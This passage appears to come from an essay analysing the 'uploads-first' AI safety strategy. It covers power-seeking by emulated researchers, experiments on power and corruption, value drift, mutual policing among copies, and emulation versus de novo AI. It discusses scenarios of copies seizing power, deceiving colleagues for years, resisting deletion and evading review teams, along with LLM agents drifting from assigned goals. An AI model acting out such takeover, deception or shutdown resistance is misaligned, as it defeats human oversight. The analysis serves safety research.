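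Managers could weaken the selfish motives for seizing power by treating the copies well. Wyeth remarked that most of his own preferences have diminishing returns to scale, so a copy like him who already had a comfortable life would gain little from owning the planet. But comfort wouldn't satisfy a copy who thinks she is saving humanity. A project that chose candidates for their devotion to AI safety would probably get fewer selfish seizures of power and more well-meant ones, since the people who fear the danger most have the strongest reason to act alone.

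She could also claim that supporters of the strategy had always wanted something like this, since some of them hoped that early emulations would take a decisive step to stop the competition. In the 2010 discussion, Shulman imagined emulations making possible a single world power that could balance the speed of AI development against its dangers, then take billions of subjective years to design a safe AI. A copy who had read this before her scan might ask why she should wait for permission. If she acted without it, she would be disloyal, because she had accepted limits that left such decisions to other people. But she wouldn't see herself that way, and a test for greed or cruelty wouldn't have identified her.

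Wei Dai worried that power might corrupt even carefully selected candidates. He told Wyeth that uploading them seemed "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier" than his own plan, which is to pause AI until people understand how to do philosophy reliably. He also worried that selfish values might be "normative or convergent". Selfish values here are ones that refer to the person who holds them, such as wanting *my* life to go well. Reason might support such values, or many kinds of minds might arrive at them after reflecting for long enough. In either case, a copy could become selfish without being corrupted, just by thinking carefully for centuries as planned.

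Dai offered this as a possibility, not a prediction. He also feared that people who controlled entire galaxies might do terrible things with them. Wyeth thought good government could prevent such abuses in a society of emulations, though he admitted that people have passed laws against cruelty to animals and still run factory farms. He said surveillance might be easier among emulations, but the suffering could be on a much larger scale.

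Psychologists can give people power and see what they do with it, but nobody can yet observe what a mind concludes after centuries of reflection.

### Giving people power in a laboratory

Studies of people in office cannot easily show whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek office. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by choosing leaders at random.

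They start from a simple model. A leader decides on an amount x to take, and each unit is worth l to her. Society accepts that she may take up to n. Each unit beyond n costs her c(p) in bad conscience, and the cost falls as her power p rises. If she starts with L, her benefit is

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0).

She takes exactly n if c(p) is greater than l, and as much as she can if it is less. Suppose two leaders each gain 5 from every unit they take, but for every unit beyond the norm n, one loses 6 and the other loses 60. Both take exactly n, so their records look the same. If power then cuts both losses by a third, to 4 and 40, the first leader takes everything she can and the second still takes n. The model assumes that power weakens conscience, so it isn't evidence for that, but it does show how a person could behave perfectly for years and still be close to behaving very badly.

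In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader divided money between herself and either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, she got 220 points and each follower got 190. She could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or gain 50 by taking a total of 60 from her followers. Some leaders could also gain 150 by taking a total of 180. Leaders earned between 12 and 21 dollars for about 15 minutes' work.

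Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), ran nearly the same game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how likely Bendahan and colleagues estimated each kind of leader was to make a selfish choice, and the share of leaders who made one in the later experiment.

| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
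|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | 39% | 24% |
| Three | Three | 61% | 26% |
| One | Four | 59% | 53% |
| Three | Four | 78% | 47% |

In the first experiment, extra followers and the extra option each made leaders more selfish, but in the second, only the extra option did. The payoffs may explain part of this difference. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each, so leaders with more followers may have thought they were doing less harm to each person. The fourth option also had a much larger payoff, and both experiments may mainly show that more people act selfishly when they have more to gain. That would be worrying for a project whose copies could gain control of the world.

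The later result is fragile as well. Giurge and colleagues had left out 14 leaders who, because their sessions were so small, might have worked out who their followers were. When these leaders were included, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may hold back when they know whom they are hurting.

Before dividing the money, the leaders also considered three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principled considerations, by about 6.6 points on a measure that averaged 39. Slightly more power over strangers seems to have affected how they reasoned about unrelated questions. If power affected a safety researcher in this way, it might distort her judgement about far more than her own pay.

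### Promises, honesty and moral identity

A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is closer to the situation of someone who promises good behaviour before her scan. They asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do in the game, and only three per cent chose the selfish option. The experimenters told everyone the result. Then 168 students became leaders for 15 rounds. Each started with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them gained two more followers, and after ten they also gained the most lucrative option.

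Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 13 of the 67 with extra power (19 per cent) never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 44 of the 94 without extra power (47 per cent). Power made a large difference, but more than half of the leaders without extra power also broke the standard they had set shortly before. They earned 59 dollars on average, so the stakes were real but small.

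The students had filled in personality questionnaires weeks earlier. Those who scored higher on honesty took less at the start, but the experimenters found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. So a project that selected candidates for honesty might start with better researchers who were no harder to corrupt.

Bendahan and colleagues found that power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone in their saliva. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that power might feed a sense of entitlement in such people. If an emulation were detailed enough to include body chemistry, its managers could lower its testosterone. But Bendahan and colleagues only measured the hormone, so lowering it might do nothing.

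*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) gives more reason for hope. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. Moral identity is roughly how central being a good person is to someone's view of herself. Power seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision. If this holds for emulations, a well-chosen researcher might behave better with power than without it.

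These results don't flatly contradict each other, because scoring high on honesty is different from caring about being good, and feeling powerful is different from controlling someone's money. Other results suggest that power strengthens tendencies people already have. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, led by Tyler Sabey, which found that power amplified emotions and leaders' existing traits. Lamprinakos and his colleagues found in 2024 that power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on which thoughts it made people more confident about.

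Power may have only a small effect on average. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. Making people feel powerful for a short time had no significant effect on how much they helped others, though the effect depended partly on whether others could see what they did. Failing to help is milder than stealing, and a temporary feeling of power is much weaker than real power, so this is only modest evidence that the copies would be safe.

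Parts of the older literature are also unreliable. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online collection of research summaries, advises readers to check any paper connected with Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who committed fraud. The collection summarises a 2010 paper by Joris Lammers and others in which powerful people condemned cheating more than powerless people did, but also cheated more. Lammers said an investigating committee had cleared that paper.

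### From a few dollars to the world

None of these experiments measures how likely a project's researcher is to turn against it. A student who takes a few dollars from a stranger chooses a lawful option from a printed list, with no risk of punishment, whereas a copy who seized power would have to deceive colleagues for years and harm people she knew. Most students who took the money would never join a coup, so the laboratory figures probably overstate the danger in that respect.

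The experiments could also understate the temptation. The students had power for minutes, and a copy might have it for decades. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then 39. Their power also grew at each stage, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the passing of time. But the experimenters chose leaders at random, whereas a project would pick the most trustworthy people it could find. We don't know whether that advantage would outweigh a prize billions of times larger.

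The games don't test well-meant seizures of power, because leaders could only take money for themselves. Bendahan and colleagues cite studies in which powerful people were overconfident and ignored advice, and Giurge and colleagues cite one in which remembering a time of power made people more certain when judging others' ethical lapses. A copy with these tendencies might be too quick to conclude that only she could save everyone. But Giurge and colleagues also cite research in which power made people more willing to lie for their own benefit and less willing to lie for someone else's. Many such studies ask people to remember or imagine having power, and both teams warn that participants may then guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly.

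In a study of 557 employees, Cislak et al. (2018) found that power over other people and control over one's own life played different roles in how senior staff came to exploit others. An emulated researcher might have enormous influence over the outside world but no say in when she sleeps. If the harm comes from power over others, managers could safely give her much more control over her own life, which might also remove some of her reasons to rebel.

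### Who would volunteer

Experiments that randomly assign people to positions of power show how power affects ordinary people, but the first people to be emulated won't be typical. Someone who hopes to run the world has a strong reason to volunteer and more reason than most to seem trustworthy in interviews.

The risk of being scanned could also affect who is emulated. One writer, who thought emulation would probably be safer than de novo AI, warned that early scans might be so risky that mostly people with an unusually high tolerance for risk would accept them. Selection could go further if emulations tried to make themselves smarter by testing random changes to their own brains. Most changes would do harm, so only people who weren't horrified at creating large numbers of broken copies of themselves would go ahead. The writer thought both steps would select against people who take caution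 seriously.

Suppose two researchers agree that a plan to disable every rival has a 60 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of causing one. One volunteered for a scan that had a 40 per cent chance of killing her and leaving no working copy, and the other refused it. The volunteer would probably be more willing to try the plan, but her choice about the scan doesn't prove it. She may have accepted the scan because she thought the work was worth dying for, and still be careful with other people's lives.

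Someone suggested scanning people whose brains were already frozen, since they would have much less to lose. This would reduce the selection for risk-taking, but it would limit the project to people who had paid to have their brains frozen. The same commenter proposed handing out Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at their conventions so that more of them would care about AI safety. Others hoped it would be easier to find candidates who cared, because people who want to be uploaded already tend to worry about AI. That worry might reduce carelessness, but it would also mean more candidates who might seize power to save everyone.

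### Whether different uploads would police one another

Managers who can't be sure of any one candidate could choose many different people. The participant in the 2010 discussion who wanted 1,000 different uploads thought it very unlikely that the project would pick too many sociopaths for the others to control. Whether this is right depends on how many people it takes to do serious harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that each candidate has a five per cent chance of turning against the project. If the project makes 20 copies of one person, and the copies all turn or all stay loyal, the chance that all 20 turn is five per cent. If it uploads 20 different people who decide independently, the chance that at least one turns is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20), but a majority would almost never turn.

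| Number of people needed to seize power | 20 copies of one person | 20 independent people |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 64% |
| Two | 5% | 26% |
| Three | 5% | 7.5% |
| Four | 5% | 1.6% |
| Eleven | 5% | about one in two billion |

Different people are safer than copies of one person only if seizing power would take at least four of them. If a single researcher could leak her own file or hide a flaw in the final design, choosing 20 different people would make disaster about 13 times more likely. The project would therefore have to prevent anyone from doing much harm alone, for example by requiring several people to approve every design change.

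In Shulman's scheme for arms inspection, countries that don't trust each other would each supply copies of their own trusted emulation, and the copies would inspect possible violations in mixed teams. Anyone could examine the software they ran in, and every member would have a separate way to alert the outside world. Messages would be short and public, so that inspectors couldn't pass secrets in code. A research project could form its review teams in the same way. If a team had emulations of three different people, all three would have to turn traitor before a betrayal went unreported. If each had a five per cent chance of turning, independently of the others, the chance of all three doing so would be one in 8,000. But a traitor could also raise false alarms whenever the research was going badly for her.

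The 20 people would probably not be independent of one another, because the same managers would choose them all, probably from the same small field and with the same tests. Any trait that the tests missed could be common among them. They would also live under the same conditions, so if the managers sold the project to an army or refused every request for retirement, all 20 would have the same grievance at the same time.

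Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of such a crisis, in which each person has a 40 per cent chance of turning. Outside a crisis, the chance is only 1.1 per cent, so the average for each person is still five per cent. The chance that a majority turns is about 1.3 per cent, 24 million times higher than before. The chance that at least one person turns falls from 64 per cent to 28, because betrayals are concentrated in crises. Calculating the risk from each person's record would badly underestimate the chance of a mass betrayal.

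Even this assumes that people decide separately within a crisis. But the first to turn would try to recruit the others, and she could have subjective decades to do it. She might struggle to find allies if she turned for selfish reasons, since each ally would want power for herself, but she would find it much easier if she had a good argument that the managers were about to get everyone killed. Choosing people with different backgrounds, or even different opinions about AI risk, would make recruiting harder, though a project might not want to hire safety researchers who doubt that AI is dangerous.

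The people doing the policing would also need to run as fast as the people they watch, with enough hardware and time to read their work. Half of the project's researchers might have to check the other half, which would use up half of the extra work a head start makes possible.

### One saved state and a single world power

A would-be dictator has to rely on soldiers, clerks and police, any of whom may refuse an order. A dictator who filled these jobs with copies of one saved state, as Shulman imagined, would not face individual refusals, and could have one copy watching every other resident. Fresh copies would replace them after a short period of work, before their opinions could change. Every copy would therefore respond to an order to fire on a crowd as the original would have, so if she would have fired, nobody would refuse.

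A "singleton" is Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the highest level that no rival can challenge. Shulman argued that emulations would make a singleton easier to create than people might expect. This increases the risk that someone with terrible values rules permanently, but it reduces the risk that nobody is in charge and emulations compete without limit. In such a world, a group that refused a risky change to its members' minds could go bankrupt when competitors accepted it. After enough of these changes, the population might care about nothing that people today would recognise as valuable. Competing groups might also spend nearly all the resources of space on spreading faster.

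Emulations could create a singleton by agreement, without a coup. Shulman's mixed inspection teams would let groups that distrust each other enforce a treaty, and he thought the groups could build up to a worldwide authority by adding more members. A project with only one lineage of copies would have no other party to make such an agreement with.

He concluded that people might do best to shape the character of the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, before competition does it for them. This would give great power to whoever did the selecting. The managers of an uploads-first project would hold the saved states of extremely capable people, and could restart those people until some copies were willing to serve the managers personally. The managers themselves would be ordinary human beings whom nobody had scanned, tested or restarted.

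## Whether values would last through long subjective time

A copy who never wanted power could still end up serving other aims, because her values might change over thousands of subjective years. Experience, isolation or editing can cause this gradual change, called value drift. A researcher might begin by caring whether AI is safe for everyone and, 800 subjective years later, care mostly about finishing an elegant theory, without being able to say when she changed.

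People also change their values for good reasons. Someone who stops eating fish after learning that they feel pain has a reason her younger self could have understood. A rough test for drift is whether the earlier person would agree with the later one's reasons after hearing them. In the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, one participant thought that people usually endorse how their values change, so a copy's changes needn't be bad. Another replied that people approve of their current values almost by definition, then revise their account of the change to look consistent, and guessed that only about ten per cent of the apparent endorsement was agreement the earlier self would have given.

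Nobody can ask an ordinary person's earlier self whether she accepts the values she later came to hold, but an emulation's managers could start a copy from an old snapshot and ask her. If the later copy took 20 years to reach her conclusion, though, an hour's summary might not persuade the earlier one, and a 20-year explanation might cause the same drift in her. Managers who wanted a yes could also try many wordings on fresh copies until one agreed. For a fair test, they would have to choose the explanation beforehand and count every answer.

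### How a copy's values might change

The longest human lives are a little over a century, so no one has observed how 4,000 years of work would change a person. One participant in the same discussion said their values had changed over the past ten years, and expected a copy running much faster to diverge quickly. Others thought that minds stabilize after childhood, though perhaps not completely.

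Suppose a researcher's values shift by one unit over a 40-year career. Over 4,000 years, she would live through 100 such careers. If each shifts her values in a random direction, they typically end up about ten units from where they started, because random shifts add up as the square root of their number. If every shift is in the same direction, they end up 100 units away. Steady pressure in one direction seems more likely for someone who does the same kind of work among the same people for centuries.

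The difference between random drift and a steady push also matters for a group of copies. A hundred copies that drifted at random would disagree badly with one another, but their average would be only about one unit from the start, so the managers could rely on the average. Averaging would not correct a steady push, because the push would move every copy the same way.

Isolation is one possible source of such a push. At 1,000 times normal speed, the copies would live through 2.7 years for each day of news from outside. They would mostly hear from one another, and a small group's taboos and grievances could displace the views of everyone else. After 4,000 subjective years, the society that trusted them would be only four years older. The Bronze Age is about 4,000 years behind us, and few people would let someone with its morals decide what a powerful AI should do. The comparison may overstate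 the danger, since societies change partly because old people die and young people think differently.

Wyeth, who is hopeful about emulations, accepts in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that a person uploaded once would tend to drift away from her original unless someone took deliberate steps to prevent it. The upload would have to keep studying the original to keep understanding the original's goals perfectly. A fast copy would find little to study, because little would have happened to the original in the meantime.

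Editing could change values much faster. In *Superintelligence 22*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter argued that minds are robust only against problems that animal brains face, such as ageing or internal bleeding. An editor could alter parts that evolution has not made robust. For example, a change that removed a researcher's boredom might also remove the unease that makes her check a result twice.

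### Replacing copies before they change

Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms contains a remedy for drift that comes from experience. It has five steps:

1. Save a candidate's state.
2. Start many copies from it, put them through psychological tests and staged situations, and watch what happens inside their software.
3. If the copies prove loyal, keep the saved state. If they don't, choose another.
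4. Start the working copies from the state that passed.
5. After a short time, delete each working copy and start a fresh one in her place, before her values can move far.

The tests are evidence about the saved state, and the tested copies never go to work. A copy who has been lied to and tempted for a month may well have become bitter, but the working copies remember none of it. The method depends on copies agreeing to their deletion, or at least not resisting it.

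Checking whether an emulation's values would last also requires tests as long as the job, because a one-hour test can't reveal a change that takes eleven months. At 1,000 times normal speed, a full year's rehearsal takes less than nine hours, so the managers could run one. But if they plan 4,000 one-year careers and want to be fairly sure that no more than about one would go wrong, they would need some 12,000 rehearsals without a failure, which would take three times as much computing as the work itself.

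Those rehearsals would be hard on the people in them. Bradley and Saad (2025) hold in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI developers should avoid both building systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. An emulated person has about as strong a claim to moral consideration as any software could, and a project would be deceiving thousands of copies of her to test whether she is safe.

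Storing an emulated researcher's values is easier than keeping them stable while she runs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of values perfectly, and to run institutions that pursued them for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Her saved state is also a file, which can be kept unchanged with enough backups, but the person running from it changes because she can't do research without learning.

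Hanson's objection on Overcoming Bias, that brief copies of a single version would innovate less, is serious. If a person's values were in a separate part of her brain, the managers could lock that part and let the rest learn. But if Hanson is right that minds don't divide so neatly, a reset that undoes a year of drift in her values also erases the skills she learned that year.

He also suspected that selecting for more loyalty would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams. He offers no measurement of this, but a project that kept only the saved states whose copies never argued with their managers would probably end up with poor scientists.

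Part of the research is about values, because someone has to work out what a powerful AI should aim for. A copy is badly placed to answer that if her managers stop her whenever her moral views begin to change. The project could let her think for longer and treat her conclusions as advice, which fresh copies and people outside the project would judge.

### Four thousand careers of one year

Suppose the project divides its 4,000 subjective years into successive careers. Every copy starts from the same tested state, spends three months reading what her predecessors wrote, does research, adds her own notes and stops. With longer careers, copies spend a smaller share of their time reading, but their values have more time to drift.

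| Length of each career | Number of careers | Years spent reading | Years left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Ten years | 400 | 100 | 3,900 |
| Forty years | 100 | 25 | 3,975 |

With one-year careers, the project keeps three-quarters of its time, and losing the rest seems worthwhile to limit any drift in values to a single year's worth. The table doesn't account for knowledge that a researcher can't write down. *Progress update* (2018), from the research non-profit Ought, describes a similar arrangement with much shorter turns. In its app, Relay, participants take turns editing a shared workspace, each with a strict time limit such as ten minutes. Some participants found it hard to know where to start in a long document that others had written.

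The copies would have the same problem. If each leaves 50 pages of notes and reads 300 pages a day, the reading takes up the whole three months after about 540 careers and the whole year after about 2,200. So somebody has to condense the notes into a fixed-length handbook, which each copy will revise before she stops.

Suppose the first edition contains the rule that no design may leave the project until a separate team has spent a year trying to break it. Copy 212 reads that the teams have always found the faults within a month, so she shortens the year to a month. Copy 1,040 reads that no team has found a fault for centuries, partly because the teams now stop after a month, and she limits the rule to doubtful designs. Copy 2,600 finds no record of anyone having doubted a design, so she deletes the rule to save space. All of them cared about safety as much as the first copy did, and each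 made a sensible decision based on the record she had.

Resentment could build up in the same way. A copy with one year of complaints about her managers might dismiss them, but one who reads 2,000 years of complaints on her first morning might not.

A small model shows which parts of the handbook are most at risk. Let d₀ be the gap between the first edition and what a copy would have written without any guidance. If each copy moves the handbook a fraction s of the way towards her own inclinations, the gap after n careers is

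d = d₀ × (1 − s)ⁿ.

Even with s at 0.001, less than two per cent of the gap is left after 4,000 careers. In more elaborate models, where learners teach one another in a chain, the outcome can also depend entirely on the learners' starting assumptions. This is partly reassuring, because the handbook moves towards the opinions of someone the project chose for her judgement. But the managers will have included some rules because she wouldn't have thought of them, such as a warning about her own blind spots, and those rules gradually disappear.

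Language models show something like this pull, although they are a weak stand-in for people. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 instances of the same model, each given only the previous one's version. The final texts often differed significantly from those after a single step, so one step wasn't enough to predict the result. Open-ended instructions, such as taking inspiration from a text, produced a stronger pull than instructions to rephrase it. If copies behaved similarly, proofs and test results would change less over the handovers than general advice about how to run the project.

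Work on AI agents comes closer to the example. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from 2024 and 2025 as managers of a simulated fund. The models were told to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to invest in companies with low emissions. All but the weakest model kept almost entirely to the profit goal for 30 rounds. But when the stronger models took over from a run in which the weakest had already given in, several of them also strayed from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 reliably resisted across all the tests of this kind.

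In another version, many models identified the right goal after taking over and put new money into the right shares, but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A copy might similarly do honest work on top of a predecessor's flawed design. The researchers also gave models their own earlier records along with a new, opposite goal, and two of the models consistently kept to the old goal. An earlier study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), found that the models' tendency to continue earlier patterns explained more of the drift than the length of the record did.

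These agents had a goal written into their instructions, whereas a copy's values are part of who she is, and she might notice a bad handbook sooner. When Menon and colleagues tried a simulated emergency room, they also found that the effect depended heavily on the setting. Still, the experiments show that a mind that behaves well alone can behave worse after reading a predecessor's record, and that testing it alone won't reveal this. The project should therefore test copies with the notes they will actually receive, including the notes from a career that went wrong.

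It could also keep the managers' original instructions and the raw test results where no copy can alter them. Every few decades, it could start a copy who has read only the original instructions, show her the current handbook, and ask whether this is the project she agreed to join. If the review rule had been lost gradually, she would see the whole change at once. She might also object to a conclusion that was strange but correct, and someone would then have to spend time explaining it.

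The managers may eventually want to replace the saved state with a copy who has gained ten years of skill. They should compare her with the first saved state rather than the one she would replace. If they accept any change of up to one unit from the previous state, a hundred replacements could leave them with a copy 100 units away from the person they chose.

### When rivals edit their copies

All of this assumes that the managers want the copies' values to stay the same. In a competitive economy, firms that edit their workers for output may outbid firms that don't. Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", which Salamon recommended in her talk, describes a possible result, a world in which people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that usually come with them. A good contract lawyer today also has friends, a sense of humour and perhaps a taste for music. An emulation's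 owner could keep the legal skill and remove whatever uses processing power without earning money.

*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book, describes a more extreme possibility. Artificial minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services, until little distinguished one individual from another. If consciousness weren't the most efficient way to do a job, the minds that outcompeted the rest might not be conscious, and the world could have an advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it.

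Competition between firms could erode values even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose that each round of editing raises workers' output by five per cent and has a three per cent chance of damaging some value that no test measures. By the tenth round, a firm that refuses to edit its workers has rivals that produce 1.63 times as much on the same hardware, and it can't pay its bills. After 50 rounds, there is a 78 per cent chance that the surviving firms' workers have had at least one such value damaged.

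A project without rivals escapes this pressure, because nobody can bankrupt it for being slow. It can refuse every edit, keep careers short, use three times as much computing on rehearsals as on research, and accept the loss of innovation that Hanson predicted. This protection lasts only as long as the project's lead, and managers could recreate the pressure within the project by giving running time to whichever copies produce the most.

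The pressure could also begin before the first good emulation exists. Shulman warned in 2012 that early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had gradually altered to make them more productive, and that a company or state that waited for better ones might lose an enormous advantage. He therefore asked whether emulations that nobody fully trusts could help make trustworthy ones.

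## Whether working on emulation would bring dangerous AI sooner

The laboratories working on emulation might also produce neuromorphic AI, which, unlike the damaged early emulations that worried Shulman, would not be a copy of anyone. If neuromorphic AI arrived first, people pursuing the uploads-first strategy would have helped cause the disaster they were trying to prevent. This risk was part of why the 2011 workshop advised against speeding up emulation.

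### Opinion between 2009 and 2011

*Singularity Summit 09* (2009), Sandberg's blog post about a New York conference for people interested in advanced AI, described emulation and de novo AI as "two somewhat competing routes". Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a workshop at the conference, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI. She gives no figures, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample. The poll was also about which technology would be safer to have, not whether anyone should try to bring it about.

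In an online discussion in 2010, Shulman wrote that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute agreed that it would probably be better to have emulations before de novo AI, though he warned that further analysis might change their minds. His reason was that a single world power based on emulations seemed more likely to turn out well than an AI that its designers had chosen because it was easy to build. He thought it was much less clear that speeding up emulation was the best use of money. For example, the theory of safe AI might need decades of work, while people might be able to set up institutions for managing emulations fairly quickly. If so, a donor should pay for the theory first, even if she hopes that emulation arrives before de novo AI.

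Others in the discussion had simpler objections. One pointed out that quite a few people already worked on emulation and very few on safe AI, so an extra dollar would do more if spent on safe AI. Another thought emulation would come long after engineered AI however much anyone spent on it, so the money would be wasted.

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 summit and published a short report. The participants' collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate the technologies behind emulation, even though they put the chance of a "win" at only about 14 per cent if de novo AI came first. They thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation, and they treated timing as the tiebreaker. Accelerating these technologies would, if anything, make superintelligent machines arrive sooner, and they thought that having less time to prepare would lower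 the chance of winning. They admitted that their way of collecting expert opinions had many shortcomings.

Wei Dai noticed that the same argument counts against speeding up de novo AI. A member of the institute agreed, and said this was already part of its advice. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) recommends differential technological progress, which means advancing safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. Dai also asked whether the workshop's advice left room for speeding up particular topics within emulation research, and the institute's representative said it did. Dai suspected that emulation offered more such topics than safe AI did. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory because he thought it helped the builders of unsafe AI as much as anyone. Much of the later argument is about whether such topics exist.

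### Shared inputs

In her talk, Salamon had already noted that emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience, and that all three also speed up brain-like AI. She thought computational neuroscience, which would tell engineers how to interpret the images, was the most likely bottleneck, and that more research funding could ease it. She asked whether a given effort would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more, and by how much, but left the question open.

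Writers on AI risk call this problem coupling. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap mentions the link between emulation research and AI as a benefit. According to the summary in the blog post *Whole Brain Emulation 2* (2014), engineers could use partial results from emulation research in pattern recognition, AI and devices that connect brains to computers. These spin-offs would help to pay for the research, which is a good reason to expect somebody to pursue them.

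Neuromorphic AI is easier to build than an emulation of a particular person. A laboratory that works out how a small patch of cortex learns could build a large network that uses the same learning rule, start it with random connections and train it on any data it chooses. To copy a person, the laboratory would also have to measure the strengths of that person's individual synapses.

One reader of the workshop report thought that getting from a working model of a neuron to an intelligent machine might be about as hard as getting there from transistors. Someone replied that evolution has already shaped neurons into good parts for building intelligence, and that the brain provides an example of how to put them together. Some of the brain's subsystems are simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate those long before they can emulate a whole person.

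### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom weighed emulation against AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists three claimed advantages of emulation and Bostrom's doubts about each.

People would understand emulations better than AI, but this applies less to modified emulations, and designers could build an AI to be easy to understand. Emulations would inherit human values, but copying someone's values might take a more accurate emulation than copying her ability to do a job, and humans are often not very nice. Emulations might also lead to a slower take-off, meaning a more gradual rise from human-level ability to far greater ability. That would give people more time to react, but it would make it more likely that several rival powers emerge, which Bostrom regards as dangerous.

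Bostrom adds that emulation would probably not be the last step. If de novo AI comes first, the world goes through one dangerous transition, because AI would then handle whatever comes later. If emulation comes first, the world goes through two transitions, the arrival of emulations and later the arrival of AI. Bostrom thought emulations would make the arrival of AI safer. AI would be less of a shock to a world already full of fast minds, the gap in ability between the AI and the people controlling it would be smaller, and the leading project would have its head start in which to work. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk from both is unclear.

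The comparison can be close, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI has a 70 per cent chance of going well if it arrives first. Suppose also that the arrival of emulation has a 90 per cent chance of going well, and that emulated researchers would then raise AI's chance of going well to 80 per cent. Emulation first succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is two percentage points better than AI first.

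Now suppose that half of all efforts to reach emulation produce neuromorphic AI first, and that this goes well 60 per cent of the time. The chance of success falls to

0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.66,

which is worse than leaving emulation alone. With these figures, the effort is worth making only if fewer than one in six attempts ends in neuromorphic AI. An effort might also fail to change the order at all. If 20 attempts in 100 lead to emulation first, 20 lead to neuromorphic AI and 60 end with de novo AI arriving first anyway, the total is 68.4 per cent, even if nothing about the effort makes AI arrive sooner.

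The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI is without emulation. Let a be the chance that AI goes well if it comes first, e the chance that the arrival of emulation goes well, and s the chance that AI goes well afterwards. Ignoring neuromorphic AI, emulation first is better when e × s is greater than a, or

s > a / e.

If e is 0.9, someone who puts a at 70 per cent needs the emulated researchers to raise it to about 78 per cent, while someone who accepts the workshop's 14 per cent needs them to raise it only to about 16. If the researchers doubled that 14 per cent to 28, emulation first would succeed 25 per cent of the time. In that case, even if neuromorphic AI went well only 10 per cent of the time, it could come first in almost three-quarters of attempts at emulation before the effort did more harm than good by the pessimist's estimate.

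This fits Bostrom's list of circumstances that favour promoting emulation, which starts with pessimism about whether people can solve the problem of controlling AI. The list also includes being less worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world with several rival powers, and expecting emulation and AI to arrive close together, since a modest push can then change which comes first. The workshop's participants were pessimistic about control but still advised against promoting emulation, because they expected a push to shorten the time left to prepare.

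Most people alive today will die within a century without some dramatic advance in medicine, so someone who cares mainly about them might accept more risk to get powerful technology earlier.

### Eth's case for better probes

In 2017, Eth accepted most of Bostrom's framework but favored developing emulation first. In Eth's reading of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom seems undecided at first but later implies that he would prefer de novo AI, partly because promoting it reduces the risk of neuromorphic AI. Eth agrees that the second transition is the larger danger, so he judges emulation mostly by how it would affect that transition. He thinks that if a team of emulated researchers couldn't make de novo AI safe, biological people would be even less likely to succeed.

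He also argues that fast emulations could help teach an AI human values by showing it what they want and correcting its mistakes, giving far more feedback in a given time than ordinary people could. If emulation made neuromorphic AI feasible, wise emulations might decline to build it, and because of their speed, waiting for a safer design would take less calendar time. He thinks the first emulations would be unlikely to seize power straight away, since billions of minds with human-level intelligence already exist and none of them has managed it. That comparison leaves out the emulations' speed and their ability to copy themselves.

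His view can be drawn as a J-shaped curve, with the horizontal axis showing how closely an AI resembles a human brain and the vertical axis showing how safe he expects it to be. De novo AI, at the left, is fairly safe because designers can keep it tidy. Safety falls as AI becomes more brain-like and messier, then climbs steeply near the right-hand end, where the copy is close enough to carry over human values. Work that starts from de novo AI and moves toward emulation therefore has to pass through the less safe designs in between.

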